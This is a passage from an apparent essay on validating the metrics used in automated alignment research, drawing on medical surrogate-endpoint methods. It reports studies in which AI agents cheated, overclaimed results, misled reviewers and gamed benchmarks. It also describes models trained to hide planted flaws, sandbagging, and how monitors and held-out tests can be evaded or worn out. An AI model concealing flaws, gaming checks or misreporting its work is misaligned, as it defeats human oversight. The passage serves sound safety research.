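The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about automated alignment research, and thinks people should begin with the parts they can evaluate best. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he sorts research by how people judge it. The easiest kind to judge only requires checking whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, people check whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether its predictions come true or whether the mathematics is correct. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, has no experiment or proof to settle its questions, so people can only think about them, and their record of reaching agreement is much worse.

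Much alignment research is, on this account, normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Developers could therefore use agents to do a great deal of experimental work, including on how to evaluate research. Agents might study when a model trained on easy tasks stays reliable on hard ones, or find better ways to detect scheming. People could then use the results to automate conceptual research more safely. They would only need to build agents that do alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts, without solving the whole problem first.

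Carlsmith also expects help from outside the field. Companies that want to automate biology or engineering will have similar trouble evaluating the work, and they have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. But their solutions may arrive too late if AI research speeds up first, and mistakes in other fields may do less harm. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working but that failure is plausible, and urges developers to slow down enough to leave time for the work.

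Bowkis and colleagues would accept much of this, but their argument exposes a gap in it. An experiment can establish how a model behaved under test, but every overall safety assessment also has to address whether the result applies to a more capable model in a different situation, which is partly a conceptual question. Training agents on questions with known answers may not help enough, because an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests very well, and if those tests do not measure honesty, its predictions will not reveal that.

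Current methods for helping people supervise difficult work also do not deal well with linked evidence. In a *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until they reach a disputed step small enough for a person to judge. This suits an argument in which each step either follows from the last or does not. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, so the developer could reach the wrong overall estimate even if a person judged every small step correctly.

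Carlsmith's order of work still seems right, because even its critics need better ways to evaluate research, and agents can help develop them. The plan depends on having those methods before developers must decide about models that could do irreversible harm, and nobody knows whether the methods will be ready in time.

Wen and colleagues conclude from their experiment that, as evaluation becomes the bottleneck, people should concentrate on designing metrics that agents can improve without overfitting. People would give agents the well-specified problems and spend more of their own time on the vaguer ones. They also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would let people supervise agents on research that has no clear score.

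This would keep humans in charge of choosing the measure for longer, and so avoid the worst effects of flawed metrics designed by agents. But a metric that agents can improve without overfitting may still be an invalid proxy, and even a careful designer can find overfitting hard to prevent. Wen and colleagues had to exclude mathematics and coding from the main search because the agents kept finding shortcuts in both.

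## Testing the measure before the search begins

Wen and colleagues' advice assumes that people can tell a sound metric from an unsound one before agents begin to optimise it. Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. Some of their methods compare a surrogate with patients' outcomes in past trials. Others, used when there are no outcomes for comparison, examine how a test works.

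### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the standard definition. A measure is a surrogate for an outcome if testing whether treatments differ on the measure is also a valid way to test whether they differ on the outcome. Let *T* be the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment. DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, writes Prentice's two main criteria as

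P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*)

The first criterion means that once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received does not change their prediction of the outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must therefore show up in the surrogate. The second criterion means only that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. Encainide must have broken the first criterion, because patients on the drug had fewer extra heartbeats but died more often. A given number of extra beats therefore cannot have meant the same risk with and without the drug.

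Under this definition, a measure is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol.

Prentice's main example shows how demanding the first criterion is. Trials of breast cancer screening have to wait years for deaths, so researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. But women with the diagnosis must also face the same risk whether or not they were in the screening programme. A broader definition misses fewer dangerous cancers but also includes more early ones, which screening may have caught when they were easier to treat.

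To check the criteria, researchers need a trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, the kind of trial they hoped to avoid. They then look for any remaining treatment effect among patients with the same surrogate value. Finding none is weak evidence that the criteria hold, since a small trial could easily miss a moderate effect. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the criteria are hard to verify and match Prentice's definition exactly only for binary endpoints, such as whether a patient is alive or dead.

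Passing a test in one trial does not show that a measure is a reliable surrogate. In one prostate cancer trial, according to *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy*, the time to a recurrence detected by prostate-specific antigen met Prentice's criteria. But a related measure based on the same antigen failed as a surrogate in two analyses of many trials. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, partly because, in a large trial, better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol did not reduce deaths from heart disease as expected.

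In AI, the first criterion would require that, among models with the same score on an honesty test, knowing how a developer trained a model doesn't help predict how often it misleads users. Training on near-copies of the test would probably violate this. This use of the criterion is a proposal, and developers could try it only for misbehaviour common enough to count after release.

### Comparing effects across trials

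A surrogate can predict the outcome perfectly within each group of patients even when a treatment that improves the surrogate makes the outcome worse. Suppose untreated patients have a 1% risk of a heart attack for every 10 points on some blood test, while patients on a drug have a 1.5% risk for every 10 points. If the drug lowers the average reading from 100 to 80, it raises the average risk from 10% to 12%. Someone who had studied only the correlation within each group would expect the drug to help.

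The relationship between a surrogate and the outcome can change like this when the surrogate counts harmless and dangerous cases together. Suppose 40% of untreated people develop polyps (growths in the bowel) and one in 20 of those people later gets cancer, which is 2% of everyone. A drug halves the number of people with polyps but prevents only the harmless kind. Now 20% of people have polyps and one in ten of them gets cancer, so the overall cancer rate is still 2%.

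Statisticians therefore also compare whole trials. For each trial *i*, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *s*ᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, *t*ᵢ. They then fit a line through the results:

*t*ᵢ = *a* + *c* × *s*ᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in *t*ᵢ that the line explains. If it is close to 1, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. If it is close to 0, a treatment's effect on the surrogate is almost no help in predicting its effect on the outcome, even if the surrogate accurately predicts which patients will do well.

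*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* contrasts two measures used in breast cancer trials. The first is pathological complete response, which means that the surgeon finds no remaining tumour after the patient has taken drugs before surgery. Patients with this response do much better than those without it. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the trial-level R² between a treatment's effect on this response and its effect on survival without a recurrence or similar event was 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25). The second measure, disease-free survival, performed far better in eight trials, with 21,480 patients, of drugs against HER2, a protein that drives some breast cancers. Its R² with overall survival was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), partly because a death counts as an event in both measures.

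Despite the low value, some early measures may still work in patients who have drugs before surgery. The ASCO Post's *Distant Disease–Free Survival as a Surrogate for Overall Survival* reports that a pooled analysis of German trials found survival without distant spread to be a "robust" surrogate for overall survival in many such patients.

Trial-level estimates are uncertain because few diseases have many comparable trials. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* analysed ten prostate cancer trials with two standard methods and got R² values of 0.78 and 0.65. It also estimated that a new drug would have to reduce the hazard of progression or death by at least 17% for its effect on the surrogate to predict longer survival.

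The relationship can also change as medicine improves. Doctors now give further drugs to breast cancer patients who still have some tumour at surgery. *Pathological complete response and long-term outcomes after neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* points out that these drugs can improve patients' outcomes without changing their recorded response. A correlation measured in older trials may therefore no longer hold, even for the same disease and surrogate.

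### Comparing effects across training methods

The AI equivalent of a trial is an intervention on a model, such as a new training method. Desai and colleagues instead checked whether benchmarks for the same trait ranked 53 models in a similar order, which is more like comparing patients. Even if two honesty benchmarks had agreed perfectly, a method that raised one might have left the other unchanged. To test for this, researchers would have to apply many methods and check whether their effects on the benchmark predicted their effects on an independent measure.

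*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) offers a partial example from scientific research. It scores agents on whether they discover a good candidate and how well they have learned to rank candidates held out from the search. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 across 180 attempts, and between 0.42 and 0.75 within individual research campaigns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the learning threshold in 11 of 18 attempts but the discovery threshold in only five, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed discovery in 11 and learning in six. A laboratory choosing between these two would pick a different agent depending on which score it used. But these figures still compare agents with one another, so they do not show whether a change that improved one agent's learning would also improve its discoveries.

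OpenAI's simulated deployments are closer to a trial-level test of an alignment measure, because they let the company compare predicted changes in misbehaviour with real ones. Chen and colleagues also report benchmark gains and audit scores for ten alignment failures. So researchers have tried parts of this approach, but validating a benchmark across dozens of training methods before agents start to optimise it is more ambitious.

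AI researchers have a large advantage over doctors here, because they can train a small model with and without a method in hours or days. Suppose the true correlation between benchmark gains and independent gains is 0.9, which gives an R² of 0.81. The 95% confidence interval for an R² of that size runs from about 0.4 to 0.95 with ten methods, and from about 0.7 to 0.9 with 50. Agents could produce 50 methods quickly, which is one way faster research could directly improve the measure.

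The methods would have to include some found by a hard search, since those are the most likely to break the relationship between the two measures. The independent measure would usually be another proxy, much as cancer researchers often confirm one surrogate with another. The methods would also have been tried only on existing models, so a high R² would not show that the relationship holds for a model that can recognise both tests.

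### Evaluating a laboratory test without outcomes

Companies rarely have enough outcomes to calculate the validity of an early test, so Scannell and colleagues suggest examining how the test works. They ask how closely its biology matches the human disease, and whether its procedure and endpoints resemble those of the eventual treatment. They also ask whether researchers ran it carefully, with random allocation, blinding and enough animals. Finally, they ask about its domain of validity, meaning the diseases and treatments for which its results should hold.

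A test doesn't have to copy the whole disease. The cultured-cell system that made modern hepatitis C drugs possible lacks the genes for the virus's structural proteins, but it keeps the part the drugs attack, which is the machinery that copies the virus's genetic material. Stroke research shows what can happen when the test procedure doesn't match how patients are treated. By 2007, researchers had found at least 883 drugs that showed some benefit in animals with strokes. They had tried 97 in people, and only two clearly worked. In published animal studies of one failed drug, tirilazad, the median delay before treatment was ten minutes, compared with five hours in the human trials.

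Scannell and colleagues want evaluators to put numbers on their judgements. An evaluator might say that a test's scores probably correlate at 0.7 with patients' outcomes, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 0.8. This is more useful than a rating of four out of five, which can mean different things to different people. Scannell and colleagues estimate that, for Alzheimer's disease, an expert would need several weeks to set the criteria and another week or two to evaluate each rodent model. That is little compared with the cost of a trial, but companies often do much less. In a review of 28 briefing documents for drugs entering human trials, fewer than a third included any text justifying the choice of animal model.

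Such an evaluation might have revealed the limits of cancer cell lines. The US National Cancer Institute replaced its mouse leukaemia screen with 60 human cancer cell lines in 1985, but laboratories kept using fast-growing cells and short experiments. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Doctors had known since the 1960s that this difference predicts how well patients respond to drugs that poison dividing cells. The cell lines were therefore valid mainly for fast-growing tumours, and developers could have known this before testing the drugs in trials for slow-growing ones.

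The next generation of cancer drugs, which block the products of particular cancer-causing genes, ran into a similar problem. Cells in a laboratory line are genetically almost identical, whereas an advanced tumour contains many different kinds of cell. When researchers gave a mouse model more realistic genetic variety in 2010, switching off its main cancer gene lost most of its benefit. Imatinib, a very successful drug of this type, works well in chronic myelogenous leukaemia while the disease is genetically simple, but stops working once it becomes more varied. So a test that is valid at one stage of a disease can be invalid at a later stage.

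This case is easier to make in hindsight. Scannell and colleagues recommend studying past decisions to find out whether evaluators can tell good tests from bad ones, so the benefit of their framework is still partly a matter of judgement.

Applying the framework to alignment tests is also a proposal. For a test of honesty, an evaluator would ask whether the model has any reason to lie in the test, as it might in real use, and whether the grader recognises a misleading answer that contains no false statement. The evaluator would also list the models for which the test is expected to work, by size, type of training and ability to recognise a test. A much more capable model may fall outside that range, as advanced leukaemia did for imatinib. A developer could at least use the list to see which properties to check before relying on the score.

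Experiments need particular care when agents run them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found that Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed in 77 of 100 research tasks, and that its implementation differed from its description in 74. If agents like this helped to validate a test, their reports could make the test look better than it was.

### What genetic evidence adds

Drug developers have checked one kind of early evidence against the fate of thousands of drug programmes. A programme has genetic support if people with variants of the gene for the drug's target are more or less likely to have the disease, or something very similar. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured its value as

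relative success = P(approval | genetic support) / P(approval | no genetic support)

for programmes that had entered Phase I. They found a ratio of 2.6. It rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from a catalogue of inherited diseases, which mostly have a single responsible gene. Genetic support made the most difference in Phases II and III, where drugs have to show that they work.

The latest estimates, from October 2026, are similar. *ct-validation* (Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with the original data and got a ratio of 2.63. With a broader set of genetic evidence, the ratio was 2.65 using a commercial database of trials and 2.92 using a carefully curated public one, but it fell to 1.52 using data pooled from several public registries. The pooled data had a base rate of success of 36% instead of 14%, and at 36% the ratio could not exceed about 2.8 even if every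 supported programme succeeded. The choice of trial data therefore changed the result far more than the choice of genetic data did.

A ratio of 2.6 is valuable, but most of the risk remains. If one in ten unsupported programmes succeeded, about three in four supported ones would still fail, as pelacarsen did. The ratio also does not show that a gene linked to a disease will usually make a good target. When larger studies raised the number of genes linked to type 2 diabetes from 217 to 862, only two of the 645 new genes were targets of drugs already on the market.

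Alignment researchers could keep a similar record. For each method that looked promising on small models, they would note what other evidence supported it, such as success on several unrelated tasks or an explanation of why it works. They would then count how many methods with each kind of evidence still worked on production models. Agents generate enough methods to make such counts possible. This is also a proposal, and it would measure success on today's largest models, which is closer to a Phase II result than to a patient's survival.

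### Models with planted flaws

Another way to check a test is to try it on cases with known answers. Researchers developing a laboratory test for liver damage try it on drugs that damage the human liver (positive controls), which it should flag, and on less toxic drugs of the same classes (negative controls), which it should not. Alignment researchers have tried positive controls in *auditing games*, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

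In a 2025 game run by Marks and co-authors, three of the four teams found the flaw, which was a hidden aim of pleasing reward models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, notes that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. In a later game, teams could not tell from behaviour alone which models were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

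To make such games repeatable, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 flawed models for an AI auditor to examine. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations that displayed it, and in others by training them on 40,000 fictional documents that described it. Because the models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker method and a stronger one.

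The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. In the best tool, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the flawed model continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This raised the rate to 58.0%. A tool that shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they did not have.

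Results depended greatly on how the researchers planted the flaw. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On models trained on conversations and strongly trained to keep quiet about the flaw, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse. A developer who tried the tools only on the first kind of model would have badly overestimated how well they work.

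The experiment also showed that a proxy used to develop the tools was invalid. Full audits were too slow to run on every design, so Sheshadri and colleagues judged early versions by whether their output contained useful clues. Some tools that did well by this measure did not help the auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool revealed activity in this model related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

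*AuditBench* has no negative controls, since every model in it has a planted flaw. The scoring also does not penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A high score therefore does not show that a model is free of flaws when the auditor finds none, or that reported flaws are usually real. Including some models without planted flaws would help, though nobody can be sure that those models have no flaws of their own.

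Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may make planted flaws easier to find than ones that develop naturally. Their main results also come from a single base model. Auditing succeeded less often on models trained to hide their flaws, which suggests that it will get harder as models become better at concealment. But the experiment cannot show how much harder, because these models learned to conceal one behaviour and did not plan their own deception.

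Researchers can also plant faults in experiments to test the agents that check them. *DISCERN* (2026) gave eight models 71 research tasks with planted faults. The models diagnosed the fault and acted on it correctly in 319 of 568 attempts, or 56%. GPT-4.1 noticed something wrong but misdiagnosed it in 35 of its 71 tasks. A laboratory that relies on agents to review other agents should therefore count how many faults the reviewers correct, not just how many they notice.

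### Baselines that ought to fail

Another check is to run the test on a method that should not work and see whether it still scores well. *AI for Drug Discovery Models Often Do Not Learn as Expected*, a position paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, recommends routinely testing such methods, which it calls "misaligned baselines". They might rely on a crude rule or on badly scrambled inputs, or ignore the chemistry the model is supposed to learn. If one scores nearly as well as a sophisticated model, the sophisticated model may not have learned the chemistry either.

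*Some challenges and opportunities for AI in preclinical drug discovery* (2025) describes researchers who trained a model on pictures of pairs of molecules to predict whether they would crystallise together. They had too few positive examples, so they added rotated copies of those, which had recognisable black backgrounds. The model could therefore identify many positives from the background alone. A baseline given only the corners of each picture might have exposed this at once.

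Simple baselines often do surprisingly well. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* tested methods for identifying the gene behind a genetic association. Across 445 diseases, two more elaborate methods were no better than choosing the nearest gene at picking the targets of approved drugs. Agarwal and Bisht (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, note that complex models for predicting how cells respond to drugs often fail to beat trivial ones when tested on chemically unfamiliar compounds. They also found that the choice of metric can reverse the ranking of models. An audit of 51 drug-discovery datasets, described in Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards*, found conflicting labels and leaked test data that could change which method appeared best.

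Alignment researchers have already used baselines of this kind, such as the program that labelled every record "unsafe". The weak-to-strong experiment could also have included a program that ignored the weak teacher and chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem. Its high score would have revealed the shortcut before any agent found it. More ambitiously, a developer could train a model to behave well only in settings that look like tests, and reject any benchmark that rates it as safe.

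Such baselines can show that a benchmark is bad but not that it is good, because they catch only the shortcuts that someone thought to build. A long search by agents may find others. Before the real search begins, a developer could ask agents to look for ways to score well without solving the problem. Even then, a more capable model might use shortcuts that neither people nor today's agents would find.

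### Old models with known faults

Because planted flaws are artificial, Marks suggested also testing auditors on faults that users found in released models, such as the flattery in GPT-4o. For laboratory tests, Scannell and colleagues similarly recommend designing an evaluation with one set of historical records and trying it on another that the designers have not seen. For an alignment test, researchers could use faulty models as positive controls and later versions without the fault as negative controls. A good test should flag the flattering version of GPT-4o and give a better score to the version that replaced it.

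This is a proposal, although METR did something similar informally when it treated minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed as evidence against those tests. The main difficulty is hindsight. People who know about the flattery will tend to write a test that finds it, and an AI auditor may have read about it during training. The designers would have to finalise the test before learning which faults to expect, and the auditor's training data would have to end before the faults became public. Known cases also leave out faults that models conceal well.

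Old models could still help researchers estimate how quickly a test loses its validity. Researchers could develop a test using only one year's models, apply it unchanged to models from each of the next two years, and count how many of the faults later found in those models the test would have caught. A steady decline would give a developer some basis for deciding how far to trust the test on the next model. This method would not reveal a sudden failure, such as the first model able to recognise the test and hide its faults from both the test and users.

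## Checks during the search and before its results are used

A measure can pass every test before the search and still fail once agents optimise it, because the agents may find methods unlike any the testers tried. Developers therefore need checks during the search, and more before they use the winning method in a released model. Chen and colleagues combined an unusually large number of these checks in an August 2026 study.

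Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the text a model is processing). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then posted the result to a forum and leaderboard that the other agents could read.

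### Several benchmarks instead of one

The score combined three to five benchmarks for the same failure. For each benchmark *b*, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed(*b*) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over the *n* benchmarks:

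(closed(1) × closed(2) × … × closed(*n*))^(1/*n*)

The score was a geometric mean, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. Uneven progress also lowers a geometric mean. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%. A method that closes half the gap on all three has an ordinary average and a geometric mean of 50%. An agent therefore gains little by exploiting a quirk of one benchmark.

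Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another. Three more teams each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three teams' own benchmarks. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not optimised, the average change was close to zero. A developer who looked only at the optimised benchmark would have recorded a safety gain every time.

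Using several benchmarks doesn't protect against a flaw they all share. The researchers required only that each benchmark differ from the others in at least one of subject, data, scoring or format. All three deception benchmarks that the agents optimised were parts of a single test called MASK.

### Limits on side effects

A model can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing more requests of every kind. In the team that optimised HarmBench, the methods that the researchers rejected for making the model refuse harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, against 28.6% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, compliance with harmless requests fell to 6%, when the minimum allowed was 58%. Without that minimum, the search would have selected a model that was safe mainly because it refused most requests, including harmless ones.

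In the main runs, the researchers also disqualified methods that damaged general ability. They tested each model on 200 to 300 questions each in knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. A method failed if its 95% confidence interval in any area lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a score had to drop by about 11 to 13 percentage points for the method to fail. All ten reported methods passed, even though instruction-following fell for every one of them, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five. Chance could explain any one of these falls, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. Detecting drops half as large would take about four times as many questions.

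Agents may also push up to any limit that researchers set. In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, 12 agents worked on ten failures at once. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best submission they accepted reached 21.6 and only just passed, with the lower end of its confidence interval exactly on the limit. The agents had made 341 submissions, so this one may well have passed partly through a lucky measurement. Measuring refusals again on new requests would show how much luck contributed.

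### A hidden benchmark and an untouched audit

For each failure, the researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents. It had to test the same mechanism in a different setting. The hidden benchmark for hallucination used a different dataset, and the one for power seeking used text-adventure games that the agents' benchmarks had not included. A fix for lying under pressure did not have to work on a model that lies because someone instructs it to, because the researchers consider that a different mechanism. The hidden benchmark therefore tests whether a gain depends on the original setting, but not whether the method has removed every form of deception.

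The researchers also chose a method for further study by picking the one with the best hidden benchmark score among the leaderboard's leading methods. This made the benchmark's results slightly too favourable for the chosen method, so they needed another test that had played no part in the choice. They used Petri, the automated audit described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios and judged the model's responses.

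The agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they had optimised, according to Anthropic, and the gains held up well in further tests. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also did better in Petri's audits for almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements remained when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging after the weak result on Claude Sonnet 4, although the larger models still had no more than about 33 billion parameters.

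The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed methods. But the researchers had at most eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

For two of the failures, they audited methods from several points on the leaderboard. Petri scores behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores indicating safer behaviour.

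| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method about halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The last part of the search raised the score far more than it improved the audit result. Almost all of the improvement in the audit came in the bottom half of the leaderboard. On deception, the winning method was no better than a middling one, and a method with a slightly positive score made the model worse than no training did. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. The methods may already have gained all they could from the benchmarks, or the small models may already have been about as safe as they could become. The audit result may also have kept improving too slowly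 to detect with only four methods per failure.

A developer could use audits like these to decide when to stop a search. Each decision would let the audit influence the search slightly, but would reveal much less about the audit than using it to score every method would.

### Reviewing what the agents did

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, including the data and settings. The system then locked the paper, so the agent could not invent a justification after seeing the result. Similarly, drug companies register a trial's main outcome in advance so that they cannot measure many outcomes and report whichever improved.

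A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code before it ran. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the code matched the paper. An agent that changed the code after approval had to apply again.

After each run, another monitor searched the full transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. Some agents did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already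 worked.

The true rate could be higher, because the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed. The monitor was the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. None of these reviews could have detected an invalid proxy.

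### How a held-out test wears out

Researchers can overfit even a held-out test if they keep using its results to decide what to try next. One remedy is to collect new examples, but this can be slow and expensive. Another is to limit how much each result reveals.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed a *reusable holdout* for this purpose. Researchers can do anything with the training data, but can consult the held-out data only through an algorithm. When they ask about a pattern, the algorithm checks it on both datasets. If the results are close, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If the results differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and counts this answer towards a fixed limit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes an alternative for testing a broader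 class of hypotheses.

These methods let researchers reuse data for longer, but not indefinitely. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the data needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions when researchers choose each question based on earlier answers. Asking a hundred times as many questions therefore takes about ten times as much data.

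A *ladder* reveals less still. It answers each submission only with whether it beat the best so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, show how far the measured accuracy of the *j*-th improvement can be from its true accuracy. With *n* test examples, *T* submissions and an allowed chance of error δ, the difference is at most

√(ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*)), where *M* is the number of ways to choose *j* − 1 items from *T* − 1

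*M* counts the sequences of answers that the researchers could have received by then. With 5,000 examples and 50 submissions, the seventh improvement is accurate to within 4.7 percentage points, at 95% confidence across all seven. The benchmarks in the study of ten failures had about 200 examples on average. At that size, with 150 submissions and ten improvements, the method would guarantee accuracy only to within 31 points. The agents in that study also received exact scores, so even this guarantee would not apply to them.

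People have overfitted public tests much less than such worst cases would suggest. Bertran and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019. In the first, Recht and co-authors built new versions of two image-recognition tests that researchers had used for years. Models scored lower on the new versions, but those that had done better on the old tests generally still did better, so the drop seems to have come mostly from differences between the tests, not from overfitting. In the second, Roelofs and co-authors examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see a public leaderboard while they work and a separate dataset decides the final ranking. They found little sign of serious overfitting.

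Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are usually simple. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the resulting method often consists of a few familiar choices, which cannot encode much about particular test examples. To test this on agents, they had Claude improve models on eight datasets, with tasks ranging from image classification to text prediction. Performance on the test the agents used closely matched performance on data they never saw, even after several hundred rounds on some tasks. The agents did equally well when a ladder replaced exact scores.

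The result changed when the researchers let agents see the test examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, agents scored more than 10% better on the test examples than on unseen data. In the earlier experiment, an agent could see only its score, so hiding the examples seems to matter a great deal.

In *AIRA2*, Meta's Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) attribute the apparent overfitting in earlier searches to a different cause, noisy and inconsistent evaluation, and conclude that the agents had not fitted the test examples. Their agents entered 30 past Kaggle competitions. When the agents chose their own test data and reported their own scores, they ranked above 56.8% of entrants on average after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. With a fixed, hidden test, they ranked above 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. Choosing the final entry by the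 scores used in the search worked almost as well as choosing it on fresh data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn, however, that real overfitting could appear when agents have more computing power.

In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. It developed its methods using results from six models. Over 34 attempts, the prediction error on those models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, which the agent had not seen, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

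That test had only six independent cases, whereas the datasets in Bertran's experiment had thousands of examples. The reassuring record of human researchers therefore seems to hold for agents when the test is large, fixed and hidden. But alignment tests are often small. Even a benchmark with thousands of prompts has few independent cases if the prompts all come from a dozen scenarios or a handful of flawed models.

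Bertran's experiment also suggests a check that uses few resources. The researchers summarised each method in at most 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the test. The new agent failed to match the reported score at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. This check would miss a shortcut that is easy to describe, such as "choose the most common answer", which had worked in the weak-to-strong experiment.

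### Keeping a check out of the objective

Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, was somewhat weaker than the model it was improving. It could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

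Petri had been the independent final test for the small models, but this time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is a score on the measure that guided the search. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse more or more likely to recognise a test, and methods that significantly worsened any of the ten failures. Those limits exclude some obvious ways of gaming the audit, but a second audit that played no part in the search would have provided better evidence.

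A developer with a good way of detecting misbehaviour can use it to *validate* models, by training them without it and discarding any that fail. Or the developer can *train against* it, by rewarding the model for passing. The difference follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that a model is good after passing = odds before × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad)

Suppose half of the models a developer trains are good, and the detector passes 95% of good models and 10% of bad ones. A model that passes has odds of 9.5 to 1, or about a 90% chance, of being good. Suppose the developer then trains against the detector, and it now passes 99% of good models and 90% of bad ones. Passing multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so it is almost no evidence that a model is good. For a passing model to have a 90% chance of being good again, the training itself would have to make about 90% of the models good.

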